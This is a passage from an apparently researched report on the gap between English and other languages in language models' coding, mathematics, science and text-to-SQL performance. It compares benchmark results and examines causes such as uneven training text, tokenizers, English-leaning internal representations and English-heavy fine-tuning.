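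This makes a misunderstood request an unlikely main cause of the failures, but it leaves two other explanations. A model may not know a rule, or it may know the rule and not think to apply it. Stating the rule in the instructions would separate them, since a model that failed to think of it should then succeed, but Terminal-Bench-LILT deliberately leaves the rules out. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested a similar approach outside programming, using five models small enough to run on ordinary computers. Putting the local conventions for dates, times and numbers into the prompt made the models significantly more accurate than asking for a direct translation. A programmer who knows the local rule can use the same method, but one writing software for a foreign market may not know what to specify.

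### Is 63.1% a low score?

GPT-5.5's score of 63.1% does not show that it does worse outside English, because the benchmark has no English tasks that depend on local knowledge to the same degree. Such tasks might test plurals, American date formats or the choice between "a" and "an". The score also depends on how hard the tasks were made. Kim and colleagues chose task authors partly for their ability to write tasks that challenge language models, and reviewers adjusted the mix of difficulty levels. There is no score from human programmers for comparison.

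The team made one comparison with English tasks, in a test of whether reasoning helps. It ran the top three models on 19 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench-LILT and 19 hard tasks from the original, English-only Terminal-Bench. With reasoning on, the models passed 60.0 to 65.3% of their attempts on the English tasks and 10.5 to 35.8% on the Terminal-Bench-LILT tasks.

Much of this contrast may come from how the team chose the tasks. It called a Terminal-Bench-LILT task hard if the six models together passed less than a third of their attempts at it. Half of those attempts came from the three models in the reasoning test, so low scores on these tasks were almost guaranteed. The English tasks, with pass rates of 60% or more, would on average count as medium under the same rule, so the two sets were not equally hard for these models.

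The choice of tasks also affects what the experiment can show about reasoning. The models used their default reasoning settings in the attempts that determined which tasks were hard, so tasks that reasoning helped them solve were less likely to be included in the test. Reasoning still significantly improved GPT-5.5's scores, but it made no significant difference for Gemini or Claude.

LILT sells multilingual test sets and related services to AI developers, so it benefits commercially if models look weak outside English. This does not make the results wrong, and the team published sample tasks and stated the limits of its language comparisons. But LILT offers the full benchmark only on request (LILT, 2026), which makes the results harder to check independently.

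### Newer models and other benchmarks

LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, a results page, listed twelve models in late September 2026, on a version of the benchmark that had grown to 324 tasks. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives independent scores for eleven of them on 89 English tasks, run with the same agent program:

| Model | Terminal-Bench-LILT | English Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
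| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 76.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62.2% | 72.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 62.1% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.9% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 70.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 51.5% | 62.9% |

The two columns use different tasks, so the difference between their scores is not a language gap. The order of the models is more informative, and it is similar in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean the same order), although Kim and colleagues conclude that performance on their benchmark does not follow general coding rankings. The paper's original six models also come out in nearly the same order in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), an earlier version of the English test. GPT-5.4 is last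 in both, but its poor result on Terminal-Bench-LILT may be partly due to the reasoning setting. It scored 31.2% there at its default setting and 58.4% in English at a very high one.

General coding ability therefore seems to explain most of the ranking, with some exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by about 9 points on the English tasks but only 1.5 points on LILT's. Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about 13 points on both. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which led the English test on October 1, were not yet on LILT's list.

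A separate contest shows how much the scores depend on the choice of tasks. LILT (2026) invited the public to write coding tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, and evaluated 83 of them in 31 languages. Claude passed 100% of its attempts on the Hindi tasks, 74% on the Korean ones and 22% on the Chinese ones. Hindi had the lowest average in Terminal-Bench-LILT. The contest had only three Hindi tasks, compared with 25 Chinese ones, and LILT attributes the results to the tasks people submitted, not to the difficulty of the languages.

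Independent benchmarks written in the local language suggest a similar pattern, but they do not test programming. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as filling in a spreadsheet from receipts scattered across emails. People wrote the starting ideas, software expanded them into full tasks, and reviewers who knew the language and culture checked them. An agent succeeds only if it completes the task and leaves all unrelated files unchanged. The best of nine models succeeded on 49.2% of the tasks and the weakest on 10.8%.

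*WorldBench* has English tasks built in the same way as the others, with separate American and British sets. All nine models did best in English and worst in Chinese. The tasks differ between languages, however, so the models may have scored lowest in Chinese because those tasks were harder.

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web for answers, using 300 questions that native Korean speakers wrote and checked. Leading models, including GPT-5.5, scored between 30.0% and 45.7%, well below their results on BrowseComp, a similar test in English. No model from a Korean government programme for domestic AI scored above 10.3%.

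## Does the difference appear in mathematics, science and other technical tasks?

A pupil who wants the solution to an equation does not need a program, and neither does the manager of the shop in Izmir who wants to know how many customers live in the city. For such questions, the model returns a number, a choice between options or a database query, and software compares it with the right answer. On school mathematics, the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 do almost as well in Swahili as in English, while small models can still lose 10 points or more. Wordier problems widen the gap, at least for small models, but harder problems do not reliably do so.

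### School mathematics since 2022

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi et al., 2022) introduced MGSM, a set of 250 school problems in which Peter and colleagues later found many faults. Each problem needs two to eight steps. The professional translators worked without software. For six of the languages, a single translator did all the work and another checked a random sample.

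The team tested a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and put a few solved examples in front of each problem. When the examples gave only the answers, neither model averaged 20%. When the examples also showed the steps, in the language of the question, both did much better, but not equally in every language:

| Model | English | German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese | Thai, Telugu, Bengali, Swahili |
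|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.6% | 34.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-3, after Google Translate put the questions into English | 53.6% | 47.5% | 40.7% |
| PaLM | 62.4% | 47.9% | 44.9% |
| PaLM, after Google Translate put the questions into English | 62.4% | 56.3% | 51.2% |

GPT-3 solved one of the 250 problems in Telugu and 107 of them after machine translation, so it could do much of the arithmetic but could not understand the Telugu.

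Shi and colleagues stress that PaLM scored only 3 points lower in the four low-resource languages than in the six high-resource ones, although Bengali and Swahili each made up less than 0.01% of its training text. Neither group includes English, which made up 78% of that text. PaLM scored 14.5 points lower in the high-resource group than in English, and 17.5 points lower in the low-resource group. Its scores were fairly similar in most languages other than English. It also did better in Thai (52.8%) than in French (46.4%), probably in part because of the faults in the French questions.

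By 2025 the problems had become easy for the best models. With corrected questions and scoring, Peter and colleagues found that scores in the best and worst of the eleven languages differed by only 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the three did best in English. Smaller models still had larger gaps on the same data. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B solved 99.6% of the problems in English and 81.2% in Swahili, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 solved 97.2% and 85.2%. GPT-5 Nano solved 97.6% in English and 90.0% in Telugu.

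These small gaps may not hold for every version of the test. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) varies the numbers in the problems so that a model cannot rely on having seen them. On five variants of each problem, GPT-5 scored 84.4% in high-resource languages and 64.5% in low-resource ones, and GPT-OSS 20B scored 78.9% and 31.1%. New numbers should be no harder to read in one language than in another, so the larger gaps could have come from the choice of languages, the translations or the scoring. The ranking of models also changed with the languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash came third in low-resource languages and twelfth in high-resource ones, so a company that picks a model by its French or German scores may pick the wrong one for customers who speak low-resource languages.

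The newest figures come from *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99.2% of the benchmark's mathematics problems in English and 96.4% in low-resource languages, so its error rate rose more than fourfold, from 0.8% to 3.6%. Across the benchmark, open-weight models such as Gemma 3 27B fell much further in low-resource languages than the leading commercial models.

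### Harder problems and wordier problems

School mathematics problems no longer separate the best models, so *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds harder ones. It has 500 problems in 18 languages, with 125 at each of four levels. The low level reuses problems from MGSM. The medium level has university exercises, entrance exam questions and easier contest problems, and the high level has problems from selective contests such as the American AIME. The top level has 100 olympiad problems and 25 from a collection of research-level questions.

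GPT-4o drafted the translations. Mathematicians then listed the terms in each problem that had to be translated correctly, and people who knew the language and some mathematics corrected the drafts. They found errors in meaning in up to 20% of the Swahili and Thai drafts at a given level, but in no more than 1.6% of the French ones. Unchecked drafts would therefore have made Swahili and Thai look harder for models than they are.

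At the top difficulty level, the two best models, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved about 40% of the problems. One of the strongest models solved 40.0% in English and did better in eight other languages and worse in nine. Its scores ranged from 35.2% in Swahili to 45.6% in Portuguese, a difference of 13 problems out of 125. With one attempt per problem and 18 languages, chance could account for much of that difference.

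A small model shows the effect of difficulty more clearly. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, gave three levels of PolyMath to Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in ten languages and three runs. The table adds the share of each level's text that is ordinary language instead of formulas, as Wang and colleagues measured it:

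| Level | Ordinary language | English | Average of nine other languages | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.4% | 96.5% | 79.4% | 29.3% |
| Medium | 43.5% | 74.7% | 66.3% | 45.6% |
| High | 55.7% | 53.9% | 46.1% | 28.8% |

The average gap is 17 points at the low level and about 8 at the other two. The relative drops are 18%, 11% and 15%, so the gap does not grow steadily with difficulty by either measure. In Swahili, Qwen3-4B solved a larger share of the university and contest problems than of the school problems, although the school problems are far easier. Equations look the same in every language, but solving a school problem about buying oranges depends on understanding the text. In one example, the model wrote that the Swahili text was confusing, left out a condition about one bad orange and gave the wrong answer. Adding the English version of the question to the start of the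 model's intermediate steps raised its Swahili score at the low level from 29.3% to 88.0%.

Two details weaken the comparison between levels. Human translators produced the Swahili versions of the school problems, while GPT-4o drafted the translations of the harder ones, and language models may process text from another model more easily. The school problems may also contain the faults that Peter and colleagues found in MGSM, as the German results suggest. At the low level, Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% in German and only 89.6% when it also had the English question, but its Bengali score rose to 94.4% with the same help. The model reads English equally well in both cases, so some of the German questions or answers were probably wrong.

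Some gaps appear even when a model seems to understand the wording. *XLGoBench* (2026) compares English with Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil and Telugu on algorithmic tasks, including work with graphs (networks of points and links). Software generates the tasks from templates at increasing complexity. At low complexity, scores were close to 100% in every language. Gaps appeared only at intermediate complexity, and they were largest in Tamil and Telugu. A model that solves the small version of a task has evidently understood the template, so it must go wrong at a later step, perhaps because it has more text to keep track of. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the smallest gaps on average. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 did better in Chinese than in English on a graph task.

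The gap between languages is small when a model solves nearly every task or almost none, so whether harder tasks widen it depends on how hard the benchmark is for that model.

Programming problems often have long statements even when they are hard. This is true of the AtCoder problems, where Copilot's relative drop from English to Chinese grew slightly with difficulty. Hard mathematics problems tend to use formulas in place of words. The agents that Hofman and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since their performance dropped far more on the GAIA questions than on the MATH problems.

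Most of PolyMath's 18 languages have plenty of digital text. Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026), in *PluraMath*, translated the same 500 problems into 18 more languages, from Hindi and Turkish to Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 7,000 native speakers. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked every problem. They revised fewer than ten of the Hindi translations, 427 of the Polish ones and all 500 of the Kazakh ones. Ukrainian needed only 14 revisions, which suggests that the counts reflect how strict the reviewers were as well as how good the translations were. The team also found translation errors and some wrong English answers in PolyMath.

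Hämmerl and colleagues tested 27 models and found that a gap persists between high-resource languages and the 18 languages they studied. A model's ability to follow instructions predicted its results better than its ability to translate. This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that five small models did better at mathematics in the languages they translated well into English. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues looked only at the easiest level, where words matter most, while Hämmerl and colleagues' score gives a top-level problem eight times the weight of a low-level one.

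### Science questions and school exams

For the same model, the gaps between languages are smaller on science questions than on school mathematics. Kang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 257 questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics from MMLU-ProX-Lite, a short version of a multiple-choice knowledge test that exists in 29 languages. The model scored 77.0% in English, 77.8% in German and between 71.1% and 76.5% in seven other languages. Only Swahili was far behind, at 53.6%. Telugu was 6 points behind English, compared with 27 in school mathematics. Answer options help when a model processes the language of a question poorly, and scientific terms are often similar across languages.

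In the science part of *DeepSEA*, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a strong recent model, scored almost the same in English (86.5%) as in low-resource languages (86.1%).

*mmPISA-bench* (2026) covers more languages, using human translations of questions from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, into 43 languages. The two models' performance varied somewhat between languages, but within limits the study describes as reasonable. They did no worse on machine translations, and slightly better in several settings. Both models also did better on reading comprehension than on mathematics, so long text alone does not make a question hard for a model that can read the language.

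Translated versions of the AIME contests and of GPQA-Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, also contain a few translation faults, according to *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026). These faults lowered scores in languages other than English. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a single bad translation can change a score by more than 3 percentage points.

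### One company's scores by language

AI companies also test their own models. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* lists scores for the company's models in 14 languages other than English. The scores are from MMLU, a set of four-option questions on technical subjects such as physics and mathematics and non-technical ones such as law and history.

In 2024, Anthropic published plain percentages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 90.1% of the questions correctly in English and 58.5% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, which is a gap of 31.6 points. The company nevertheless described performance as consistent across widely spoken languages and languages such as Yoruba. Later versions of the page, including those that Anthropic published in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, give each score as a percentage of the same model's English score:

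| Model | French | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.2% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 98.7% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 95.3% | 80.1% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 95.7% | 92.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 97.7% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
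| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Performance in French had little room to improve, but the relative drop for Yoruba shrank in two years from 35% to 6% for the mid-sized Sonnet models and from 54% to 13% for the small Haiku models. For Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the table, the Yoruba drop is 1.5%.

The improvement is real, but less steady than the table suggests. The 2024 and 2025 scores use one set of professionally translated questions. The 2026 scores use *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), a version in 42 languages meant to reduce cultural and linguistic bias. Anthropic also let the newer models reason at much greater length. The Yoruba score rose from 64.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the first Sonnet model that Anthropic tested with longer reasoning, and then only to 79.7% for Sonnet 4.5. The 2026 scores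 also leave out questions that went unanswered or that safety filters blocked. These made up as much as 1.7% of the total for a single score, about the size of Fable 5.2's shortfall in Yoruba.

Relative scores on a multiple-choice test also make weak models look better than they are, because guessing among four options gives 25%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 81.5% in English and 37.6% in Yoruba, which is 46.1% of its English score. Its margin over guessing was 56.5 points in English and 12.6 in Yoruba, only 22% as large.

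*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* raises the broader objection that each new generation of models usually improves in knowledge, reasoning and languages together. A rising score on a translated test can therefore look like progress in the language when the model has mostly learned more facts. Anthropic's percentages partly correct for this because they are relative to English, and more knowledge should raise the English score too. But as a model approaches the maximum in English, its scores in other languages catch up even if its command of a language such as Yoruba has changed little.

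### Questions turned into database queries

Companies keep much of their data in databases, which programs search with queries in SQL, a language made for the purpose. If the shop in Izmir has a table called "customers" with a column called "city", a model could turn the Turkish question "İzmir'de kaç müşteri yaşıyor?" (How many customers live in Izmir?) into:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE city = 'İzmir';
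```

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question into a database query. Researchers usually run the query and check whether it returns the right result, a measure called execution accuracy. When the question is in Turkish and the table names are in English, the model has to connect "müşteri" (customer) with the table "customers", which is easier from an English question. A Turkish question has an advantage when it mentions the city of İzmir. An English speaker would probably type "Izmir", and if the database stores "İzmir", the query could return no customers, because many databases treat I and İ as different letters.

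In *MultiSpider* (2022), by Dou, Gao and colleagues, accuracy was 6.1 points lower in German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese than in English. The team's method for adding extra names for tables and columns raised accuracy by 1.8 points, closing a little under a third of the gap.

*Multilingual Text-to-SQL* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiSpider 2.0, a harder version of the MultiSpider benchmark that covers eight languages, including English. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 got only 4% of its queries right, compared with 60% on the older benchmark. A system of several cooperating agents reached 15%. The drop from the older benchmark mostly reflects the difficulty of the large company databases in Spider 2.0, from which the new benchmark is adapted, although Pham and colleagues interpret it as evidence of a substantial multilingual gap.

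*EntSQL* (2026) compares the languages directly, on business questions that depend on a company's own long documents. Averaged over eight systems, the results on 100 business management questions were almost the same in Chinese and English:

| What the model received | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Question and database only | 16.5% | 15.9% |
| Plus company documents | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Plus the relevant evidence | 18.9% | 19.0% |

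In finance, scores were close to zero in both Chinese and English. Model developers support these two languages more than any others, and when pass rates are this low, any gap between them can only be small.

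## Why does the language of the request change the result?

The size of a language gap depends on how difficult the tasks are and how well the model knows the languages. A simple formula separates these two factors and helps to sort the causes that researchers have proposed.

### Understanding the request and solving the task

As a simplification:

chance of success = chance of understanding the request × chance of solving the task once understood

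Suppose a model understands 98% of requests in English and 90% in Turkish, and solves 60% of the tasks it has understood. Its pass rate is 0.98 × 0.60 = 58.8% in English and 0.90 × 0.60 = 54.0% in Turkish, a gap of 4.8 points. On harder tasks, of which it solves only 20% after understanding them, the gap is 1.6 points. The last row of this table shows an invented stronger model:

| Understands English | Understands Turkish | Solves once understood | English pass rate | Turkish pass rate | Gap | Relative drop |
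|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 60% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 4.8 points | 8.2% |
| 98% | 90% | 20% | 19.6% | 18.0% | 1.6 points | 8.2% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 0.9 points | 1.0% |

The relative drop is the same in the first two rows because the chance of solving the task cancels out, leaving 1 − 0.90 ÷ 0.98. Better problem-solving alone would widen the absolute gap. The stronger model has a small gap because it also understands Turkish almost as well as English.

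Copilot's results on AtCoder roughly fit the formula. From the easiest level to the hardest, the gap between English and Chinese shrank from 11.5 points to 2.6, while the relative drop stayed between 18% and 25%.

Kang and colleagues tested a similar idea by experiment. They divided the work of a reasoning model into understanding the question, reasoning about it and writing the reply. To remove failures of understanding, they supplied the English version of the question. To remove failures of writing, they took the answer from the model's intermediate steps instead of the final reply, which changed almost nothing. For Qwen3-4B, the Swahili scores on PolyMath compare with the English ones as follows:

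| Level | Swahili score as a share of the English score | Same, with the English version supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 92% |
| Medium | 61% | 90% |
| High | 53% | 92% |

Failures of understanding account for most of the performance lost in Swahili at every level. They are most common at the low level, where the problems consist almost entirely of ordinary words, so a model's chance of understanding Swahili depends on the task. The experiment probably overstates their role, because the English version also helps the model when the Swahili translation is wrong. In high-resource languages, the gap was smaller, and failures of understanding explained less of it.

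These are mathematics problems. For code, Tokumasu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on Python tasks stated in six natural languages. Li's team added a component that gives sentences from many languages a similar numerical form before they reach the model, and this improved code generation in several languages. The experiment used models from the generation of Code Llama and GPT-4, so the result may not hold for current ones.

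The proposed causes would act on one or both factors in the formula, and the evidence for them differs in kind:

| Proposed cause | What it would reduce | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal training text | Understanding and solving | Mostly correlation, plus experiments with small models |
| Tokenizers that cut some scripts into many pieces | Understanding | Correlation, plus experiments with small models on other tasks |
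| Internal processing close to English | Understanding | Experiments inside models that did not measure technical work |
| Fine-tuning mostly in English | Understanding and the form of the reply | Indirect comparisons, plus experiments with small models |
| Long, story-like descriptions | Understanding | Inferred from failed programs |
| Contamination | Solving, in languages without published solutions | Inferred from the pattern of scores |

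### Unequal training text

Thien Nguyen, a computer scientist at the University of Oregon, estimated the share of each language in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train models. English made up nearly 46% and Russian, in second place, 6%, according to Communications of the ACM. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little text online. Developers select from this material and add to it, so the mix of languages in a model's training data can differ, and PaLM's was 78% English.

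Technical writing may be even more one-sided. Nguyen doubts that a good source of scientific papers exists in some low-resource languages, because researchers who speak them publish in English. For code, Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu (2026), in *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here*, analysed 9.14 billion messages on GitHub and samples of code from 2015 to May 2025. They found that the share of other languages had grown in each of the places listed here, although the names that programmers give to parts of a program were still almost entirely English:

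| Where the text appears | Share not in English, 2015 | Share not in English, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions of faults and proposed changes | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| Files with comments | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| Files with text strings, such as messages for users | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| Files with identifiers, the names of variables and similar items | 0.14% | 0.28% |
| Projects with an introductory README file | 3.7% | 13.0% |

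A model can learn which words go with which code from comments next to the code they describe. Fewer than one file in eight had a non-English comment in 2025, so most languages have few such examples. When the names in code are English, a model also has to connect a request in any language with English words such as "customers".

The exact shares are uncertain. Bhuiyan and colleagues focused on non-Latin scripts, and their leading languages are Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Russian and Vietnamese, but not Spanish or Portuguese. In a second sample, with equal numbers of projects in five programming languages, non-English comments appeared in 10.2% of C# files, 17.1% of Python files and 22.0% of Java files, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 11.9%. Some of the text is also not useful for training. In December 2020, Chinese spam for gambling groups raised the non-English share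 of discussions to 27.1%. Some of the growth since 2022 may come from language models, which write many comments and can do so in the user's language.

The amount of text available in each language fits the broad pattern of results. On AtCoder, DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well in Japanese and Chinese as in English, but lost 6 to 11 points in Thai, Slovak, Finnish and Norwegian. However, the amount of text does not predict the order of languages well. Russian has the second-largest share of Common Crawl, yet GPT-4 did worse in Russian than in 18 of the other 22 languages in HumanEval-XL. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched its English score in Bulgarian, which has much less text.

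Testing whether unequal amounts of training text explain the gap between languages requires changing the mixture of languages and keeping everything else the same. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the English share ranging from 90% down to an equal 20%. The models predicted text in the other languages competitively even when each made up only 2.5% of the mixture, but they did better in English even when the shares were equal. Unequal amounts of text therefore cannot fully explain the gap, at least in these models, which had up to 178 million parameters and were tested on ordinary text, not programming.

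### Tokenizers that cut words into pieces

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from text as well. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, often starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into one, adds it to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several.

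The usual encoding stores an English letter in one byte, the Turkish ş in two and a Thai character in three. The word "customer" starts as 8 bytes, the Turkish "müşteri" as 9 and the Thai "ลูกค้า" as 18. The Thai word needs more joins to become one token, and fewer of those joins will happen if the tokenizer's training text contains little Thai. The model then has to infer the word's meaning from fragments that mean little by themselves.

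*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) measured how much the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 splits text in 111 languages. Text in low-resource languages tended to be split into more pieces, but a language's script predicted the amount of splitting better than its resource level did. The tokenizer split Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, far more than Māori and Amharic, which it does not.

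Models tend to be less accurate in languages whose words are split into more tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared the number of tokens per word with accuracy on questions in five subjects for ten models, and accuracy fell as the number of tokens rose in all 50 combinations. This agreement is limited evidence that splitting itself lowers accuracy, because languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word, and the shortage of text would push all 50 results in the same direction. *The Token Tax* concludes that the relationship probably reflects both splitting and the shortage of training text.

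*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally did better on a range of language-processing tasks when no word in the input was split. But tokenizers split rare words most often, so inputs with split words may be harder even without the splitting.

Some models perform well even in languages that need more tokens. In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026), Arabic needed about 2.4 tokens per word, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 for English. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more stable than other models as questions became longer and more complex. DeepSeek-V3.2 also did well in Bulgarian, where Tokumasu and colleagues suspected that extra tokens had hurt the scores.

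In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the tokenizer by training 14 models with about a billion parameters each, using the same design, sources of text and starting values but different tokenizers. The training text was 40% English and 15% each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The models' scores on standard tests differed noticeably, which Altıntaş and colleagues attribute to the tokenizers. Part of the difference could come from the amount of text, because each model received the same number of tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for one tokenizer and 471 for another. As a check, the researchers also trained four models on equal amounts of text.

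The team then asked simple questions in all five languages and altered the wording as users might, for example by typing Turkish on an English keyboard, which turns ş into s. Typing errors and similar noise hurt accuracy more outside English. This suggests that someone who types "musteri" for "müşteri" may see a larger drop in accuracy than someone who misspells "customer". The test does not measure the ordinary gap between languages, because the team chose questions that most of the models answered correctly before the changes.

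Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages, yet it still broke many Arabic words into small fragments. The first few of the model's 12 layers (the successive stages of its calculation) then mostly put the words back together. The review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that many performance gaps between languages come from such mismatches between a language and the model's design, rather than from some languages being harder to learn.

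### English inside the model

A language model's last layer produces output that is converted into a probability for every token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to earlier layers to see which word the model would predict at that point, a method called the logit lens. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used it while Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake. English words for water, lake and sun appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". English equivalents did not appear first for grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

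The team repeated this with 720 sentences for each of four open-weight models. When writing Mandarin, Google's Gemma 2 passed through an English equivalent for 71% of words, Mixtral for 69%, Llama 3.1 for 55% and Cohere's Aya for 41%. Aya's training covered 23 languages, while Gemma's was mainly in English.

Information that researchers can read from a model's middle layer may not affect its answer, as *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out. Schut and colleagues therefore also tested whether changing a model's internal numbers changed its output. They calculated the difference in these numbers between sentences about a topic, such as animals, and other sentences. Adding this difference to the model's internal numbers while it was writing pushed it towards the topic. Differences calculated from English sentences worked better than those from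 the language in which the model was writing, so the English-like representations do influence the output.

According to a widely held account, which *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises, a model converts the input into a shared set of concepts, works with those, and converts the result into the output language. The concepts may lie closer to English when English dominates the training text, but English may not be essential to this process. Harrasse and colleagues trained one model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese only, and its middle layers still used the same internal features for different languages. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that some researchers improved a model's performance by injecting English representations, while others found that the shared representations hardly depended on the mixture of training languages.

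*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that write code. It reports one study in which English served as the hidden intermediate language in two Llama-family models, and another in which interventions on English representations affected the generated code.

Working close to English may help a model with technical tasks in Turkish, because the model can then use what it learned from English manuals. Nothing above shows that it makes the model worse at them. Any harm would come from the model wrongly converting the question into the shared concepts, which the formula counts as a failure of understanding. Converting back into Turkish matters less for programming, since the answer is mostly code.

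### Fine-tuning mostly in English

After initial training on existing text, developers fine-tune a model, for instance on examples of instructions with good replies. If most of the examples are in English, the model may be less reliable at following instructions in other languages, including instructions about the form of a reply. That could explain why the small models on AtCoder wrote such short programs for Japanese prompts. In PluraMath, a model's ability to follow instructions predicted its mathematics scores better than its ability to translate did.

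The closest evidence on code suggests the opposite. When Wang and colleagues compared English and Chinese instructions, models with instruction training lost slightly less performance in Chinese than models with only the initial training. The comparison did not vary the language of the fine-tuning examples, so it cannot show how more Chinese examples would have affected the results.

Fine-tuning can also change the language a model reasons in. Kang and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who found that training a model with rewards for correct answers pushed its intermediate steps back towards English. This could widen the performance gap between languages if the model misreads the original question, or narrow it if the model reasons best in English.

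Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a small model separately on Arabic, Chinese and German text and compared its internal features before and after. The largest changes were in the last layers, where the model turns shared concepts into words of a particular language. This supports the idea that weak output in these languages comes partly from too little training in them. The experiment used ordinary text, not instructions or programming tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would misread a request for a program.

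### Long, story-like descriptions

In one AtCoder problem, a cake is cut into 16 pieces, and two people want to take A and B pieces. According to a note, neither person may take two adjacent pieces. This is possible if neither wants more than 8. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a program that applied the same rule to the leftover pieces, as if they belonged to a third person. If the two people each want one piece, 14 are left over, so the program wrongly answers that it is impossible.

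Longer problem descriptions give a model more chances to make such mistakes. Suppose a model interprets each sentence correctly 99.5% of the time in English and 99% of the time in Thai, and a single misreading makes the program wrong. With 5 sentences, the median for LeetCode problems, it would interpret the whole description correctly 97.5% of the time in English and 95.1% in Thai. With 12 sentences, the median for AtCoder, the figures would be 94.2% and 88.6%, so the difference grows from 2.4 to 5.5 percentage points.

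Tokumasu and colleagues read 50 of DeepSeek's failed programs for story-like AtCoder problems and attributed 20 of the failures to the story. This shows that stories can mislead a model, but not that they do so more often in one language than in another. The main results also fit poorly with the idea that stories cause the language gap, since DeepSeek scored 15 points lower in Japanese than in English on the shorter LeetCode problems but about the same in both languages on the longer AtCoder ones.

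### When Japanese or Chinese does better than English

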